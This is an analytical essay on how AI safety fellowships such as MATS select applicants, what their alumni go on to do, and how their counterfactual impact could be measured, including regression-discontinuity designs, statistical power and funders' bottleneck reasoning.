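Before adding up the grades, MATS multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant. A physicist who had the same grade in every category, but whose research experience was distant, would therefore lose a fifth of the total score.

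At the third stage, applicants chose "streams", each a research agenda with one or more mentors. The mentors reviewed the applicants to their stream, gave some of them work tests or interviews, and ranked the ones they wanted. The counts in the table come from the part of the analysis titled *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Point in the process | People | Share of applicants | Share of the row above |
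| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the last round | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a test, interview or ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Got a ranking from a stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The summary at the top of the analysis gives about 600 as the number of people who reached the last round, but the count is 804. The lower number seems to describe the empirical track, which sent 638 people through. The others include people from different tracks and people who got in by special routes.

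The second stage removed the most people (1,187), but the streams were more selective, ranking fewer than a quarter of the applicants who reached them. MATS then put 63 of the 189 ranked applicants on a waiting list. Each of them was wanted by at least one stream, so with enough mentors and money, MATS could probably have admitted a somewhat larger cohort without going far below its usual standard.

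Offer rates also varied by track. About 6% of applicants to the empirical track got an offer, compared with 4% in policy and strategy and 2% in compute infrastructure. These rates are rough because people could apply to several tracks and the analysis counts them in each.

### How well the process picks people

The composite score helped predict which applicants the streams would want. According to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, when empirical applicants whom a stream ranked are randomly paired with ones whom no stream ranked, the ranked applicant has the higher score in about 82% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is partly because most people with low scores never reached a stream. Among applicants who reached the last round, the figure falls to 68%.

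Some applicants reached the last round despite low scores, and their results give some idea of whom the cut-off usually removes. Streams ranked 11% of one group of 118 such applicants, compared with 24% of everyone in the last round. MATS also let 14 people through based on a coding test, and streams ranked five of them but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had got through in the normal way. So the cut-off probably removes some people mentors would have liked, but it is hard to say how many because MATS didn't choose these exceptions at random.

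Programmes mainly want to know which applicants will do good research. The best available measure of this is mentors' ratings of their fellows. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares these ratings with what MATS knew about each fellow beforehand, such as education, test results and reviewers' scores. This information accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in the seventh cohort, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth. The written summary gives the figure as "under 25%", which is wrong for two of the three cohorts. None of these figures is precise, because each comparison included only 55 to 67 fellows.

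The coding test did worse. In the same three cohorts, its scores predicted who got in, but the cross-cohort analysis found almost no relationship between the scores and mentors' ratings. The overall recommendation is to drop the test or give it less weight.

That may be good advice, but mentors rated only the applicants who got in. An applicant who did badly on the coding test and still got a place must usually have had some other strength, such as a very good research record. The test could therefore look useless among fellows even if it would be quite useful for telling all 2,203 applicants apart. The same problem affects the other comparisons, so they are decent evidence that MATS can't make fine distinctions among its best applicants, but much weaker evidence that it can't tell the best from the worst.

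A rejection therefore isn't very informative for someone just below the line. Fellowships also look for different things. Żurek's example is MATS and Astra, a fellowship at Constellation, which seem similar but may have different admission criteria, so a strong match for one could be a poor match for the other.

### The people who are turned away

MATS made no offer to 2,077 applicants for its tenth cohort. There is almost no public information about what people do after MATS or any other program rejects them.

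About 26% of the tenth cohort's applicants had applied before. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants and 6.2% of newcomers. It attributes most of this gap to the earlier stages, but its figures suggest that the last round contributed more. Returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely to reach the last round (49% against 31%) and, once there, about 1.8 times as likely to be ranked (26% against 15%). These ratios are approximate because the last-round figures are supposed to cover only the empirical track, and the analysis gives inconsistent totals for that track.

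Returning applicants may have become better researchers or just better at filling in the form, or people who came close the first time may have been more likely to try again. MATS asked only whether someone had applied before, so the data can't separate these explanations. The data also leave out everyone who gave up. According to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, MATS received about 4,800 completed applications for the four cohorts before the tenth, and only 569 applicants to the tenth said they were returning. Even allowing for repeat applications and for those who got in, most rejected applicants probably didn't try again for the tenth cohort. Some of them will have found jobs or other fellowships in the meantime.

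Applying can take a lot of time. yeedrag spent 22 hours on an application to an earlier MATS cohort, including 13 on questions for particular streams and five on tests, and didn't get an offer. If everyone who reached the last round for the tenth cohort had spent that long, the total would be about nine years of full-time work. One person's hours are a poor estimate of the average, but the total is likely to be years rather than months.

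*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) examines rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, which the author and colleagues had received or asked for. Almost all the letters advised applicants to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot. The BlueDot recommendation is useful to beginners, but not to people who have already taken its courses and keep getting the same advice.

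The author would prefer different rejection letters for near misses, people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong kind of programme, and people who are unlikely ever to be a good fit. ML4Good, which runs introductory camps, already has seven versions, including one that invites overqualified applicants to teach. The Horizon Career Accelerator goes further, offering its strongest rejected applicants a paid trip to a workshop in Washington and $400 towards having someone review their next applications.

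Programmes could also pass good applicants to each other. Żurek suggests letting someone who narrowly missed one fellowship go straight to the second round at another. The rejection-letter post favours this kind of idea but expresses doubt that organisations trust each other's judgement enough, or have the staff time. Applicants also adapt their answers to each programme, which makes it harder to see where else they would fit. Other people are already working on a shared database, although the post leaves open how it would fit with data protection law.

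These suggestions are sensible, and the ones that take little time or money seem worth adopting even without further evidence. But the letters show only what organisations send, not whether a more helpful letter keeps people in the field. A fellowship could test this by sending each recipient one of two versions at random and checking a year later who was still in the field.

### What alumni do afterwards

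In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment or control, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research.

Of the 46% of alumni who answered the survey, 78% were still in the field. The share of all alumni still in the field would be 36% if every nonrespondent had left and 90% if every one had stayed. Neither extreme is plausible, but people who had left may have been less interested in answering. If half of the nonrespondents were still in the field, the overall share would be 63%.

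The definition matters about as much as the missing replies do. If only jobs and internships count, the bounds are 23% and 77%. Independent research can be valuable, and some people choose it, but others do it on short grants while they look for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue with.

The difference between working full-time on AI safety and being hired by an AI safety organisation is even clearer for fellows who stayed on after the main programme. MATS offers an extension of six months or more, and reported in 2025 that 75 of the 98 fellows in its latest cohort were taking it. MATS found that 61% of an earlier group of 36, who finished the extension in 2024, were working full-time on AI safety by that December, but only 6% were at technical safety organisations. Another 33% were doing independent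 research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate, and 17% hadn't found employment. Most of the 61% must therefore have been independent researchers or doctoral students.

MATS has more recently claimed that 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded start-ups in the area. In one announcement the figures cover alumni in general, but in another they cover only people who graduated before 2025. The narrower version makes more sense, because many later fellows would still have been in the extension.

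MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. In the unsigned analysis's table of results, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. In the 2024 survey, too, alumni who had gone through hiring rounds credited MATS with improving their skills (49%) more often than with giving them credentials (38%). But according to the analysis's summary of the 2025 results, which doesn't match its table, alumni credited MATS mainly with connections and a stronger résumé, and mentioned skills less often.

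The employment figures from 2025 are less useful. In the most recent group, 17 of 18 respondents supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and all 18 at a leading AI company. Both figures could be true only if the survey counted nearly everyone's employer as both. Respondents were also more engaged and successful than the average alum, so the analysis treats the results as an upper bound.

To look beyond MATS, Żurek cites Chris Clay's dataset of more than 600 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships. Clay chose programmes that he thought could lead directly to a job, including the fellowship at GovAI, a governance research centre. About 80% of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. Clay produced this figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted, and describes it as directional. He also estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows worked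 at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

The dataset includes only people who list the fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay thinks they make up between a third and a half of all alumni. Someone who left the field might remove an old fellowship from their profile, as might a well-known researcher who wants fewer messages from strangers. The table applies the same bounds to his result as to the MATS survey.

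| Source | Share of alumni covered | Share of them in the field | If everyone else left | If everyone else stayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS survey, 2024 | 46% | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Clay's profiles, higher coverage | 50% | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Clay's profiles, lower coverage | 33% | 80% | 27% | 93% |

The two results don't necessarily confirm each other, since they could easily share a bias: both are more likely to miss people who have lost touch with the field. MATS fellows also make up a third of Clay's profiles. Żurek doubts that the true share across these programmes is much above 80% and sees several reasons why it might be lower, particularly for short or remote programmes.

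Other fellowships tend to give examples instead of rates. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* mentions more than 200 fellows and lists 27 with their employers. It lists one former fellow under GovAI, but a profile on the same page has her at Microsoft, which shows how quickly such records go out of date. According to a copy of its 2026 announcement, Anthropic hired more than 40% of its fellowship's first cohort full-time. Such a hire is easier to verify than "working in AI safety", but Anthropic can use its fellowship to try out possible staff, whereas most programmes have few jobs of their own to offer.

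Better data may become available. MATS has advertised for an Impact Analyst, preferably someone who can automate data collection or do causal inference with small, messy datasets. It will need causal inference to find out how many alumni would have entered the field anyway.

### People who do more than one fellowship

In Clay's dataset, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, with 12.4% doing one before and 11.1% doing one after. The true numbers are probably higher, because people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles and the current fellows haven't had time to do another.

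Clay thought so many second fellowships didn't seem very efficient. If 11% of the 2,000 to 2,500 people graduating in 2026 did another fellowship, they would take up roughly 220 to 275 places. Whether that is a waste depends partly on who would otherwise have had those places. A repeat fellow could displace someone on the waiting list at MATS, but may displace nobody at a programme that can't fill all its places.

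Some evidence also suggests that people use one fellowship to prepare for another. Only 9.5% of ERA's fellows had done a fellowship beforehand, but 20.2% did one afterwards. The pattern was reversed at MATS, where 15.1% had done one before and 6.9% did one after. Clay found 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI, and 13 between SPAR and MATS. Going from a part-time SPAR project to full-time research at MATS is a fairly natural progression that few people would consider wasteful.

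The comparison between ERA and MATS is a little unfair, though. A MATS fellow who needs another six months can usually get them through the programme's extension, which accepts about 80% of applicants. Someone at a programme without a similar extension would have to join another fellowship, and would then count as a repeat fellow. So MATS's low figure may partly reflect the fact that its extension doesn't count as a second fellowship.

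One commenter on Clay's results had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared them to undergraduates who do several internships. Another thought it reasonable that some people need three months to change careers and others need six. But a third wondered how many take a second fellowship mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant.

A shortage of jobs would produce the same pattern. The 17% of extension fellows without employment in late 2024 had already had more training than most fellows get, so lack of training probably wasn't the whole problem. Someone in that position might reasonably take another paid fellowship while they kept applying for jobs. I suspect the pattern reflects both further training and waiting for work, but LinkedIn profiles can't show how much of each, because people don't list unsuccessful applications.

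## What a placement rate does not show

Even a complete list of where former fellows work would not show what a fellowship added to the field. A placement makes the field larger only if the fellow would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, argued this in 2026 after auditing 17 talent programmes. If either condition fails, as much good work would have been done without the programme.

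Suppose 80 of 100 fellows get jobs in AI safety, and 60 of them would have got one without the fellowship. That leaves 20 people whose careers the fellowship changed. If employers would have filled 70% of those 20 posts just as well with other applicants, the field gains nothing from 14 of them, and the fellowship has added six people. In general,

people added = N × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − f)

where N is the number of fellows, p₁ is the placement rate, p₀ is what the rate would have been without the programme, and f is the share of the extra posts that employers would have filled equally well. The placement rate is 80% everywhere in the table, but the number of people added runs from less than one to 28.

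| Fellows (of 100) who would have got jobs anyway | People added if f = 90% | If f = 70% | If f = 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 4 | 12 | 28 |
| 60 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The formula sometimes understates what the field gains. If the runner-up for a post takes another AI safety job that would have stayed empty, the field still gains a person. Some fellows also don't compete for an existing post. One MATS alum wrote that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, wouldn't exist without the programme, and if that's right, the fellowship led to jobs for other people too. A commenter on the audit pointed out that universities mostly train people for jobs that already exist, while many AI safety jobs appear as the fellows graduate. That makes it hard to tell whether a programme filled an opening or helped create it.

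The evidence on f is limited and mixed. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they hired very selectively and turned promising people away. That suggests a high f for junior posts. But *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, a grantmaker's case for these programmes, describes institutions competing ruthlessly for a small pool of people who are qualified, productive and familiar with the field. Both can be true because a fellowship's best graduates and its average ones compete for different jobs.

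Employers could settle much of this. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied. She found no such evidence from the 17 programmes. The closest was from 80,000 Hours, which says that 15 of its headhunting placements went to candidates the employer wasn't otherwise considering, but this doesn't show that the employer would otherwise have hired someone worse.

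### What the programmes publish

The audit covered research fellowships such as MATS and LASR Labs, policy fellowships such as Horizon and Talos, and broader programmes such as BlueDot's courses. Thomas-Walters used AI to find what each programme had published about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What she looked for | Programmes (of 17) |
| --- | --- |
| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
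| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate for the survey behind an outcome claim | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to the headline figure | 2 |

The audit could count only public evidence, so a programme with good private evidence would score zero. Still, some of the missing items, such as how many people answered a survey, would take only one sentence to publish. Several of the best-looking numbers also come from recruitment or fundraising documents. LASR Labs' claim that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security appears only in recruitment posts, and Talos's 70% (58 of 83) appears only in an appeal for donations.

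Programmes that discuss the counterfactual mostly ask their alumni what would have happened without the programme. Of the alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. MATS also reports that for 78% the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The 78% must be a share of those who had published, since it is larger than 68%. The figure is hard to use because it combines "possibly" with "probably", and someone who thinks there was a one in five chance that MATS made the difference could honestly tick "possibly".

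Thomas-Walters was more struck that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people that keen are the most likely to have found their own way into the field, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than what it does for them. Her worry is fair, but the answer is weaker evidence than she suggests, because it shows only that the stipend wasn't what brought these people in. They might still have needed a mentor, and 72% of alumni said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant share of its value.

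She also thinks that the best-funded organisations share the fewest details. She contrasts BlueDot with AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and published an outside assessment in full. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied that MATS has the most money of these programmes and shares a lot of data. MATS is at least one large exception to the pattern, since the audit itself calls it one of the most transparent of the 17.

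Kidd suspects that AI Safety Camp commissioned its assessment because its fundraising was going badly, and that richer organisations had no strong reason to do the same. The timing fits, since the camp quoted a preliminary result from the assessment in an appeal warning that it would probably end without more money. An organiser said instead that the staff had never had time for a proper follow-up and wanted to test their own beliefs.

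### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

The organisers paid Arb Research $10,000. Sam Holton, the lead author, expected nearly every participant to be already on the way into AI safety, and was surprised by how many seemed to owe their position to the camp.

Arb Research looked up 101 attendees of three online camps. It found 21 who had published nothing in the area before their camp but had since published something other than their camp project or its sequels. Arb then excluded 13 of these because they already had research experience in AI or a related field. The remaining eight give its preferred conversion rate of 7.9%.

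This is better than asking alumni, because it uses public records and includes people who ignored the survey. But previous experience is a rough way to decide who needed the camp. An experienced researcher might never have turned to AI safety without it, and a beginner might have published a year later anyway, as most doctoral students eventually do. Without a group of similar people who didn't attend, there is no way to know how many of the 21 belong in each category. In Arb's survey, four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal, while eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going.

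Arb puts the cost of a new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000. These are the middle two of four estimates, which range from $6,000 to $60,000 depending on the camp's budget and on whether 5% or 10% of its participants convert. The estimates account only for whether the person would have entered the field anyway. If f were 70%, as in the example above, $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher would become $40,000 to $100,000 per researcher added. Arb acknowledges that more researchers won't advance the field if money is what limits it, and says it couldn't tell whether money or people were scarcer.

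The assessment was also less independent than "external" implies. Arb's two directors were alumni of the camp, and they and the organisers could comment on the report before it was published. One of them, Gavin Leech, appears in the report as a typical researcher produced by the camp. However, Holton did the investigation independently, and the report includes the unflattering estimate of 1.6%.

### Applicants just above and below the line

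Thomas-Walters's remedy is regression discontinuity, a method that others have used to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator. Suppose a fellowship scores every applicant out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. An evaluator waits 18 months and plots each person's score against whether they work full-time on AI safety. Better applicants are more likely to have such jobs whatever happens, so the line should slope upwards. But an applicant with 71 is barely different from one with 69, except that one got in. If the fellowship helps, the line should therefore jump at 70, and

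effect at the threshold = success rate just above it − success rate just below it

Comparing all the fellows with all the rejected applicants would instead mix the effect of the programme with the reasons for choosing those people.

The design requires little new data collection because programmes already have the scores, and the evaluator can find most of the outcomes on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. A programme would need fresh consent from past applicants or a documented legal basis for reusing their data. BlueDot accepted 342 of 450 applicants in 2022, so Thomas-Walters goes too far in claiming that every programme she audited rejects a large majority of its applicants. But the selective fellowships do have many applicants who scored just below the threshold.

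Comparing applicants just above and just below a programme's admission threshold is valid as long as the two groups are alike. It can therefore work even for programmes that admit everyone who meets an absolute standard instead of filling a fixed number of places, although one commenter objected that their thresholds aren't arbitrary. The comparison would be unreliable if staff moved the threshold to admit someone they liked.

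Thomas-Walters argues that small differences in score mean little, citing a senior researcher's retrospective ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, collected by a forum writer called LawrenceC. On a ten-point scale of promise, the average rating changed by 0.05 between the early and later assessments, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37. The two strongest performers were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

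This sounds damning, but the standard deviation doesn't by itself show that the early ratings predicted little. It depends on how much the juniors differed from each other. If both sets of ratings had a standard deviation of s, the correlation between them would be

r = 1 − 1.37² ÷ (2s²)

The early ratings would be very informative if s = 2, where the correlation is 0.77, but nearly useless if s = 1, where it is 0.06. The story of the two strongest performers is suggestive, but it is based on only two people.

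*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* argues that it is hard to tell who will do well at a job and even harder to tell who could become a great safety researcher, and that people who do poorly in one role may do well in another that looks similar. Regression discontinuity works even if applicants who score 40 are much worse than those who score 90, as long as those who score 69 and 71, on either side of the cutoff, are about the same.

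### Too few people near the line

Cohort size is a bigger problem. Suppose the true success rates are 80% just above the threshold and 60% just below it, and an evaluator has n people on each side. The standard error of the gap, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n)

With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the gap is 8.9 percentage points, so the true gap of 20 points is only about 2.2 standard errors. With 15 in each group, the true gap is about 1.2 standard errors. Researchers usually call an observed gap statistically significant only if it is at least about two standard errors. The table shows how often a study would reach that threshold.

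| People on each side | True gap of 80% against 60% | Chance of a significant result | True gap of 80% against 70% | Chance of a significant result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 1.2 standard errors | 23% | 0.6 | 10% |
| 50 | 2.2 | 61% | 1.2 | 21% |
| 80 | 2.8 | 81% | 1.5 | 31% |
| 300 | 5.5 | Over 99% | 2.8 | 81% |

A gap of 20 percentage points would be a big effect for a programme that lasts a few months, but a study with 50 people in each group would still fail to detect it about two times in five.

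These odds are also for a simple comparison of two groups. To get 50 people on each side of the threshold, an evaluator would probably have to include some who scored well away from it, and would then need to fit a sloping line on each side to allow for differences in ability. If scores are spread evenly, comparing the two lines at the threshold doubles the standard error, so the 2.2 standard errors become 1.1.

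LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA takes 30, according to the audit. MATS now takes about 120, but most of them won't be near any threshold. Thomas-Walters recognises that most programmes are too small to do this alone and would like several to pool their data. Failing that, she would compare admitted applicants with near misses and leave out the fitted lines. Pooling would make the sample much larger, but it would show the programmes' average effect, not which ones work.

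One commenter worried that people would read an inconclusive result as proof of failure. With 15 people in each group and an observed gap of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to +52 points, so the fellowship could be slightly harmful or very effective. Another commenter replied that concluding a programme has no effect requires a separate test, and that a funder can still use a small study to adjust an earlier estimate.

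A further difficulty at MATS is that its composite score only helps decide who reaches the last round, where mentors choose. Mentors ranked 11% of one group of low scorers who reached that round, and about two thirds of all ranked applicants got offers. Crossing the score threshold might therefore raise someone's chance of an offer by only seven percentage points. If the fellowship raised the success rate of those who got in by 20 points, applicants just above the threshold would succeed about 1.5 points more often than those just below it. Detecting that difference would take roughly 9,000 people on each side, and the whole round had 2,203 applicants.

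A more promising comparison is between the 126 people who got offers and the 63 on the waiting list, each of whom at least one group of mentors wanted. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second succeeded, the gap would be about 2.8 standard errors. The people with offers were presumably a bit better on average, so the comparison would tend to overstate MATS's effect, and anyone who later got in from the waiting list would have to be analyzed separately. Even with these problems, it would be far better than the evidence that exists now.

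### What near misses leave out

Comparing participants with near misses doesn't show what would have happened without the programme, because being rejected can itself change what near misses do. LawrenceC knew a few people who gave up on AI safety after rejections from MATS or REMIX, an interpretability programme. If a rejection drives someone out of the field, admission looks more beneficial in the comparison, although the programme caused the loss.

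Comparing fellows with applicants who were narrowly rejected can also understate the effect of fellowships. A rejected applicant may get into another fellowship, in which case the comparison shows how much better one fellowship is than the other, and a small gap wouldn't mean that fellowships in general have no effect.

Competition for jobs causes a subtler error. Suppose a fellow and a near miss apply for the same post, and the fellow gets it because of the fellowship. The fellows' success rate rises and the near misses' falls, so the gap widens, but the field has the same number of people as before. Even a large, flawless study of this kind would therefore provide no information about f.

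The method also applies only to people at the margin, because no near miss resembles the strongest participants. A commenter who had rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good and other programmes said they run a camp for 15 mostly for the best three, whom they often expect to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have found a job without help, so a programme may make the most difference to those at the margin.

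Her answer is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the matter. If a star contributes ten times as much as an ordinary fellow, a programme that raises the star's chance of entering the field by 5 percentage points does as much good as one that raises an ordinary fellow's chance by 50. An evaluation at the threshold can help a funder decide whether MATS should take 130 people instead of 120, but it is much less useful for deciding whether MATS should exist.

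### A study with a comparison group

The closest thing to such an evaluation in effective altruism is a study of the EAGxAustralia 2023 conference by Fodor and Tidmarsh, who helped organise it. They surveyed attendees before the conference and again six months later, and gave the same questions to people who were in contact with the movement in Australia but hadn't attended. They then compared how much each group changed, so they didn't need to ask attendees whether the conference had changed them. The questions included donations, friendships in the movement, opinions about causes, and how recently people had volunteered or applied for a job.

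Of 20 numerical measures, only donations changed significantly more in one group than in the other. Attendees' giving barely changed, while non-attendees' giving fell by A$1,263. Fodor and Tidmarsh thought this difference was spurious, and they were probably right. The survey asked about the previous six months, so someone who gives once a year, in June, would report that donation in September but not in March.

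The null result is weak evidence that attending has no effect. Only 78 people completed both surveys, in groups of 40 and 38. A researcher who replied to the study calculated that groups of this size gave it about a 23% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 points on the attitude and behaviour scales, and that an 80% chance would have required about 200 people in each group. The groups were also very different at the start. Attendees had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for the others. Comparing how much each group changed removes constant differences of this kind, but younger and better-connected people might have changed differently even without attending.

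A member of CEA's conference team welcomed the study but didn't expect it to change the team's thinking. CEA believes much of the value comes from a few people who find a job or a collaborator, which a survey of average attitudes would miss. Fodor and Tidmarsh had also raised this possibility. The belief may well be true, but it is convenient for anyone running a programme because it makes almost any small study irrelevant. Anyone who holds it should say what evidence would test it, such as a list of those few people and an independent check of what each would have done otherwise.

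They suggested that a larger conference could take about 60 borderline applicants and admit half of them at random. That would make the two groups comparable, but with only 30 people in each, the study would still miss most effects of a realistic size. Their own evaluation cost about A$10,000, mostly for staff time.

### Kidd and his critics

Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS exists chiefly to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. Some of its alumni wouldn't have entered the field otherwise, but MATS chooses the strongest applicants it can find, and many of those would presumably have entered it eventually. He gave Arb Research much the same reply in 2024, adding that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

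As with BlueDot's 2022 alumni, starting earlier has some value. If the 60 fellows in the opening example who would have got jobs anyway start six months sooner, they do 30 extra years of work in total, the same as the six added people working for five years each. But f applies here too, so if employers would have had someone equally good in 70% of those posts during the six months, the gain falls from 30 years to nine.

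There is little evidence of how much time MATS saves. In the MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Those numbers are low for a programme whose main aim is speed. However, they concern publications, not jobs, and alumni who thought their paper wouldn't otherwise exist had no delay to report. Thomas-Walters pointed out that the time until someone's first job is easy to observe, so an evaluator could compare it between fellows and applicants who were narrowly rejected.

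Kidd also argued that the best applicants would go elsewhere if they had a better option, since MATS pays modestly and carries less prestige than a full-time job at a safety organisation. That shows that MATS was their best option when they accepted, but not what they would be doing two years later if MATS hadn't existed.

Another commenter, who compared the field unfavourably with global health, proposed that MATS choose one cohort by lottery from its best applicants. Kidd gave three reasons against it. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks that every cohort counts and that slightly worse fellows could do lasting damage. His mentors are volunteers who won't work with people they didn't choose. And the results he cares about most, such as new organisations, usually take another six to 18 months to appear.

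The point about mentors is strong, because a programme has nothing to offer without them. But it still leaves room for a lottery when a mentor can't decide between two applicants, since nobody would have to work with a fellow they didn't want. If the rankings are mostly noise near the threshold, a lottery there would make selection only slightly worse. Some commenters thought a lottery would be unfair to applicants, while others thought it would be fine if the programme announced it in advance.

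Thomas-Walters replied that the shortage of time is a reason to study past cohorts. Studying them requires no lottery or change to the current programme, and for older cohorts the 18 months have already passed. Kidd has no obvious answer to this. The advocate of a lottery still preferred one, because a programme that studies its own past could try several analyses and publish the one it likes. To prevent this, the advocate wanted programmes to register their definitions and methods publicly before anyone sees the data, and ideally to have someone classify the outcomes without knowing who had been a fellow.

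The argument about private evaluation is harder to judge. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had done several highly detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS, and that its staff might be better at this than outsiders. Experts disagree about whether some of the field's best-known research makes AI safer or more dangerous, so an evaluator who only counts jobs and papers could badly misjudge a programme's effect. *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, written from inside a funder, reports surprisingly high returns "after digging into the numbers", which slightly supports the idea that the private evidence is favourable.

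His critics answered that a grantmaker looks for the best grants available, which is a different job from measuring what a programme caused. They gave the example of GiveWell, which relies on specialists to measure whether a treatment works. A commenter who has worked with Manifund, a funding platform, asked Coefficient Giving to publish at least its rough estimates for grants above $10 million. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better than an internal one and said he would fund such a team himself if he didn't have such an obvious conflict of interest. But he doubted whether anyone could hire the right people.

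Kidd is probably right that few evaluators have the expertise to judge the value of safety research, but they don't need it to find out whether the people on a waiting list got jobs. Coefficient Giving's private work may be excellent, but other donors can't check it, and neither can applicants deciding whether a fellowship is worth three months.

The audit soon prompted at least one organisation outside the 17 programmes, ML4Good, to publish an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and the full cost per outcome. ML4Good also said that it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort. If that camp has about 15 participants, ML4Good will have to combine results from several camps to detect anything but a very large effect.

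## Bottlenecks and how the models direct money

Funders rarely have a comparison group to look at when they decide on a grant, so many of them reason from a pipeline model instead. The argument has four premises:

1. One stage limits how many people end up doing useful work.
2. The funder can tell which stage it is.
3. Money can widen that stage.
4. The field will use the extra people who get through.

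If all four are true, the funder should pay to widen that stage. If any of them is false, the grant may expand the programme but not the field.

Kairos relies on all four in explaining the $50 million it raised in 2026. In April, staff from Kairos and Constellation had argued in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* that the field was now shorter of generalists than of researchers. Their evidence was mostly their own experience and anecdotes from organisations they knew. Kairos thought this shortage was limiting how much money the field could absorb. Coefficient Giving gave Kairos two years of funding to run more workshops, support more university groups, start an incubator and build a shared database of candidates. Kairos thanks Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind these plans, so the two organisations' views of the bottleneck shouldn't count as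 independent judgements.

Kairos's plan also reflects its estimate that its most promising participants now have an impact within months. When it expected this to take years, it considered moving away from young people, but it is now spending more on university groups. The estimate may only be a result of how fast its programmes have grown, so it is a weak basis for such a large decision.

The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp put the cost of a new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000. To match even the $30,000 figure, the $50 million grant to Kairos would have to bring in almost 1,700 people in two years, in a field of perhaps a few thousand. Kairos doesn't promise anything like this, and much of the money is for other things. But if the grant brought in 200 people who wouldn't otherwise have joined, the cost would be $250,000 each, and whether that is a good price depends heavily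 on what they go on to do.

### How the largest funder reasons

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed about 200 people. Most of them were doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future, often by preventing catastrophes. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the purpose was to make better grants. Staff mostly invited people whom they or their advisers knew and expected to do a lot of good.

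Before the survey, the staff thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had mattered more than 100 times as much as the rest. The answers suggested that influence was spread much more evenly. Respondents divided credit among 34 named influences, giving 60–70% of it to organisations, 20–30% to books and other content, and 10–20% to groups and discussion platforms. This is some evidence against concentrating all the money on one programme, though it reflects the average effect of past efforts, not the effect of additional money.

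Rose also used the survey to suggest a possible investment. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of all the credit that went to groups, and he suggested that there might be room for much more impact at places like Princeton and MIT. He noted that some groups were newer than others. The gap could also reflect which universities the advisers' contacts had attended, or what kind of student each university attracted, and in those cases a better-funded group at Princeton might do little to close it. Rose treated the results as one input among many, and warned that the survey captured mainly success stories and that most of the influences it recorded dated from 2015 to 2018.

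Coefficient Giving's current open call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, covers almost any project that increases the number of careers devoted to these risks, supports people already in the field or spreads relevant knowledge. It also lists areas where staff think training may be relatively neglected, such as information security and compute governance (policy on the chips used to train AI). Applicants can learn something from the call about where the funder sees a bottleneck, but not how many extra careers a grant has to produce.

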